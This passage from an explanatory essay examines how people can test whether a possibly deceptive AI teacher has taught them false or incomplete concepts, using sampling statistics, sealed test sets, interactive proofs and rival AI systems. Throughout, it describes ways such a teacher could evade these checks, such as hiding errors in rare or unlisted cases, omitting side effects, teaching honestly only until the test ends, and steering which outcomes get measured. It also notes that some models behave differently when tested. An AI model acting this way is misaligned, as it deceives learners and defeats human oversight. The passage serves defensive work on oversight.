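- control the answer key, so that wrong predictions count as correct

### Errors in rare cases

The earlier examples of "grue" and of shortcuts in chest X-rays showed how a false concept can pass by accident. A deceptive teacher could instead choose which cases its concept gets wrong. Let *e* be the share of divergent cases, the ones where the concept as taught gives a wrong answer. A randomly chosen case has a 1 − *e* chance of not being divergent, and *n* independent cases all miss with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance that the test includes at least one divergent case is therefore:

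```
P(at least one divergent case) = 1 − (1 − e)^n
```

| Number of test cases | 1% of cases are divergent | 0.1% of cases are divergent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (as for three of the grandmasters) | 11% | 1% |
| 71 (enough to detect the grandmasters' average rise) | 51% | 7% |
| 258 (as in Monza) | 93% | 23% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Testing a concept on roughly 3/*e* cases gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, where *e* is the fraction of cases the concept gets wrong. Twelve chess puzzles would almost certainly expose a concept that is wrong half the time, but would usually miss one that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

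These figures describe a learner who applies the taught concept perfectly, so that a single wrong answer proves the concept wrong. Real learners make mistakes of their own. Suppose the tester knows from long experience that people get 75 percent of cases right after honest teaching, and wants to detect a fall to 74 percent. With 80 percent power and 5 percent significance, the number of cases is:

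```
n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 11,600
```

The tester uses 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because they are looking only for a fall. At ten minutes per case, the test would take more than 1,900 hours.

If people apply the false concept as reliably as they would an honest one, their accuracy on divergent yes-or-no cases drops from 75 to 25 percent. Two percent of all cases must then be divergent to lower the overall score by one point. In a test of about 150 cases, a perfect learner would have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one divergent case.

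If someone can write the taught concept as a computer program, the program can serve as the perfect learner, because it makes no careless mistakes. Testers can run it on thousands of cases with known outcomes, then use a much smaller test to see whether people learned the same rule. This won't work for a concept that experts can apply but nobody can write down. The colon-cancer feature, for example, might need a trained image model, which would make errors of its own.

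Testers can also choose more of their cases from situations where a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose 1 percent of mushrooms belong to deadly species, and the taught concept calls a tenth of those harmless but is otherwise right. The concept is then wrong about only 0.1 percent of all mushrooms, so testers would need a random sample of about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including one of these errors, but only 29 if they sampled just the deadly species. With human learners who are right 75 percent of the time, sampling just the deadly species reduces the number needed to detect the fall in accuracy from more than four million to about 460.

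This defence works only if the testers know which cases are dangerous. A deceptive teacher that knew they were concentrating on deadly species could put its errors among mushrooms that cause slow kidney damage, which nobody had listed as dangerous. A sensible test would therefore include some cases chosen at random from everything the learners are likely to meet. The random part of the sample still has to be large, because it is the only protection against errors where the testers did not think to look.

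### A true concept with something left out

A teacher can also do harm without teaching anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception by language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", or misleading people with true statements through framing or emphasis. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates models that mislead while keeping to the facts, draws on research showing that people do this too. A speaker can change what listeners conclude by stressing some facts over others or by changing the order of the arguments.

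An AI system could teach doctors to recognise tumours that will shrink when treated with a certain drug, but leave out the fact that the drug damages the heart. Suppose scans confirm that the doctors predict shrinkage correctly in 90 percent of new patients. The concept makes no prediction about the heart, so there are no divergent cases and *e* is zero. The chance of detecting the omission is therefore zero, however many tumours the doctors assess.

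The obvious defence is to ask about side effects. Researchers could ask the doctors to predict each patient's heart function and survival as well as tumour size, then compare the predictions with what happened. If the doctors predict tumour size well but fail to predict the heart problems, what they have learned is true but incomplete.

Asking whether a drug causes harm is easy, but finding out may be hard. If 5 percent of similar patients have heart trouble without the drug and the drug doubles that to 10 percent, a trial needs about 430 patients in each group to detect the difference. The team must also think to measure heart function. A broad measure such as death from any cause can reveal harms that nobody thought to list.

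Testers can also question the teacher directly. If they ask whether the drug affects the heart, the teacher has to reveal the problem, refuse to answer or say something false. A false statement is easier to check than an omission. A vaguer question, such as whether there is anything else they should know, makes it easier for the teacher to leave the problem out again.

There is some evidence that training can make models more candid when questioned. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to admit when it had given a false answer. On new factual questions, the model gave false answers 39 percent of the time, but when asked whether its answer was true, it reported correctly 96 percent of the time. The paper also used a task in which an AI tutor secretly tries to get the user's email address or send them a suspicious link, which is closer to a deceptive teacher with its own aim.

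The 96 percent comes from a model that the researchers had trained on this kind of admission, using questions similar to those in the test, so it is weak evidence about a teacher without such training. The figure also covers only false statements. To admit an omission, a teacher must recognise which of the many things it left out would have mattered to the learner.

### Knowing the test cases

A teacher that knows which cases are on the test can pass even if the concept it teaches is often wrong. It could teach foragers a concept that is wrong about half of all mushrooms, as long as it is right about the 40 in the photographs. An honest team can do a milder version of this by accident when it reuses a test set.

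People who have no contact with the teacher should therefore choose the cases after the teaching has ended, and keep them sealed until the test. This works well against a concept that is wrong half the time, because the chance that 40 randomly chosen photographs would include no divergent case is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Sealing the cases helps much less against rare errors. Even without knowing which cases are on a 40-case test, a teacher can expect that it will probably miss an error that occurs in one case out of a thousand.

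The cases also have to be new to the teacher. If they come from a published archive, the AI system may have seen them in its training data, and locking up a copy afterwards achieves nothing. Photographs taken after the lesson avoid this problem.

Even then, the teacher may know enough about the source of the cases to deceive the testers. If it knows that they work at a hospital that treats only adults, it can teach a concept that fails in children and still pass, without knowing anything about the individual patients on the test. The testers could respond by drawing cases from several sources, chosen only after the lesson.

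Finally, the AI must not resume teaching after the learners pass. If it keeps advising them, it could teach honestly until the test is over and then introduce something false. This is a realistic concern because some AI models have behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested. A pass is evidence only about the lessons that came before the test, so any substantial new lesson needs a new test.

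### Controlling the answer key

A test scored by the teacher does not protect against a false concept, as the mushroom example showed. Marking the same answers against laboratory results would reveal the error but not whether the teacher was deceptive, since an honest teacher who believed the concept would produce the same scores.

Outcome scoring is the right defence only if the outcomes are independent of the teacher. If the AI teacher also drafts the diagnoses in a hospital's patient records, a test scored against those records is partly scored by the teacher. The AI system could also influence the result by choosing which outcomes to measure. For example, it might propose testing a plan for an electricity grid by its effect on prices, where the plan does well.

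Someone other than the teacher should therefore decide what counts as a good outcome and measure at least some of the results directly. For example, if a system has labelled 10,000 slides, pathologists can relabel a random 300 without seeing its answers. If the system mislabelled 1 percent of the slides, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those errors. The pathologists would still need to be right when they disagreed with the system, which is doubtful when it is better at the task than they are. Measuring patient survival avoids this problem because survival doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

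### What interactive proofs guarantee

Computer scientists have a theory of how to check claims from someone who may be lying. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited resources questions a more powerful *prover* that it does not trust. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to rules learned from data. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who pays a seller to collect data and train a model, and then has to decide whether the model is good.

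Let *L*(*h*) be the share of cases that a rule *h* gets wrong, and let *L*(*H*) be the lowest share that any rule in some agreed family *H* can achieve. The verifier wants a rule that is nearly as good as the best in the family:

```
L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε
```

The proof system has two guarantees, each of which may fail with a small probability δ. *Completeness* means that if the prover is honest, the verifier will accept a rule that meets this standard. *Soundness* means that no prover, even one with unlimited computing power, can get the verifier to accept a rule that does not meet it. The verifier can always refuse to accept any rule.

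If the family contains a rule that is almost never wrong, the verifier can check a proposed rule by drawing fresh random cases, comparing the rule's answers with the correct ones, and rejecting the rule if it makes too many mistakes. The number of cases needed depends on ε but not on how complicated the family is. Learning a good rule from scratch takes more cases as the family gets more complicated, so checking can take far fewer cases than learning. This is a held-out test in which a computer applies the rule, and it supports the basic idea behind testing a teacher that knows far more than the tester.

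Checking is harder when every rule makes mistakes. If the proposed rule is wrong 15 percent of the time, the verifier can't tell from those errors whether the prover has found the best rule available or is hiding a much better one. For some families of rules, the prover can supply evidence that no better one exists.

For example, a rule might call a mushroom poisonous if its cap is wider than some cut-off. The prover claims that 15 percent of all mushrooms are poisonous with caps under 4 centimetres, and that another 15 percent are harmless with caps over 6 centimetres. If so, every cut-off misclassifies at least 15 percent of mushrooms, because a cut-off low enough to get even one of the small poisonous mushrooms right gets all of the large harmless ones wrong. The verifier can check the two percentages with a modest random sample of mushrooms.

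Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of *d* cut-offs, where checking takes roughly √*d* cases and learning roughly *d*. With 10,000 cut-offs, checking takes about a hundredth as many cases as learning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But they also construct a family of rules where checking takes about as many cases as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds methods for more kinds of rule, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) tries protocols between provers and verifiers on language models that check computer code. Nobody has shown that checking takes far fewer cases than learning for the sort of concept a large neural network might teach.

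Another of their techniques would be useful in tests with people. When the verifier needs answers to particular cases that only the prover can supply, it mixes in cases whose answers it already knows, and the prover can't tell which ones they are. If a prover lies about 10 percent of the answers, 30 planted cases have a 96 percent chance of catching it. A team that relies on an AI system to label its test cases could likewise plant some whose answers it knows from laboratory results. As with divergent cases, a prover that lies about only one answer in a thousand would probably not be caught.

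The guarantee covers only the average error. If ε is 1 percent, the proof system may correctly accept a rule that is wrong in the most dangerous 0.1 percent of cases. The guarantee also requires that the verifier's own cases have correct answers and come from the same source as the cases where people will use the rule, and that the rule be explicit enough for the verifier to apply. The theorems therefore don't show whether a person who heard the rule understood it, or what side effects acting on it would have.

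### Rival teachers

A second AI system could help to find rare errors by pointing out cases where its concept disagrees with the teacher's, so that testers can check which is right. For example, two concepts for identifying mushrooms might give different answers for only one mushroom in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three such mushrooms, while the second system could supply 30 immediately. When the concepts disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. Testing the 30 mushrooms in a laboratory would usually be enough to identify the better concept if it is right in three-quarters of the disagreements.

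But the rival might be dishonest too, and could present only the disagreements it wins. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how to prevent this when at least one of two provers is honest. Its method lets a learner choosing the better of two models draw at random from all the cases where the models disagree, even when such cases are far too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

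The method relies on a way to check a count without doing the counting. Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible mushrooms, listed in an agreed order. One prover claims that the models disagree about 1,000 of them, and says how many of those are in each half of the list. If the total is false, at least one of the two smaller numbers must also be false, because they have to add up to the total. The other prover points to a false one. The first prover must then divide that half in two and make another pair of claims. After 20 rounds, only one mushroom is left, and the learner checks it.

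To draw a random disagreement, the learner picks a random number, say 613, and asks for the 613th disagreement in the list of mushrooms. The learner then uses the counting method to confirm that 612 disagreements come before it. A dishonest prover can't substitute a more convenient mushroom without making a false claim about the count, which an honest opponent can expose.

The provers can also supply the correct answers. If they disagree, the learner checks one disputed answer itself to find out which prover lied, then relies on the other. That one check is enough for the learner to choose, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's. Canetti and colleagues show that with one untrusted prover, getting as close would require checking almost every possible case.

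They also deal with cases where some mistakes are worse than others. Confusing two harmless mushrooms, for example, should be penalised less than calling a deadly mushroom safe. Their method draws cases more often when the two models' answers are far apart, because at least one model must then be badly wrong. The guarantee is weaker, because the chosen model's average penalty may be a little more than three times the better model's.

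The provers have to do more work than the learner, and in general they may have to examine every possible case, which is impossible for anything as varied as tissue slides. The learner must also be able to check any case it chooses. If it can get the correct answer only for random cases, it needs at least 1/η of them, even with two provers, where η is the extra error it is willing to accept. For an extra error of 0.1 percent, that is 1,000 cases. A team that relies on archived patient records has this limitation, because it can't look up the outcome of a patient who was never treated.

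A real test would probably use the simpler version, with a rival that proposes disagreements and people who check a random selection of them. The rival could also name consequences that the teacher had not mentioned. The theorems don't cover this, because they assume that both models are answering the same question.

### Where the defences stop

Two rivals may make many of the same mistakes if they learned from the same data or if one company trained both. Suppose each concept is wrong in 1 percent of cases and they share four-fifths of those errors. Checking every disagreement would expose only 0.2 percentage points of the teacher's errors and leave 0.8 points undetected. The method of Canetti and colleagues would still meet its guarantee, which is only to find the better of the two.

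Using rival systems from different companies, trained on different data, should reduce the overlap in their errors, but nobody can measure the remaining overlap without finding the shared errors some other way. Both systems might also aim to deceive the learners about the same thing, and then neither has a reason to reveal the deception. Random cases scored against real outcomes can still expose an error that both systems make.

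Dangerous situations that nobody can sample are a harder problem. Testers can't cause a war to see how an electricity grid would hold up, or start an epidemic to check a rule for containing one. Giving such cases more weight doesn't help if there are none to draw. Testers could simulate them, but the simulation would rest on untested assumptions, and a deceptive teacher could put its errors there.

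People can limit the damage by relying on the concept only in the kinds of case that the test covered. Foragers tested only on autumn mushrooms, for example, would go back to their old methods in spring. This gives up some of the benefit of learning from a more capable system, and it works only if people can tell when a case is unlike those in the test. They would have no reason to stop using the concept in a case that looks ordinary but differs in a way only the teacher understands.

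Tests designed to find hidden faults can also miss them. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) reports a detection method that raised no false alarms but missed many of the malicious assistants.
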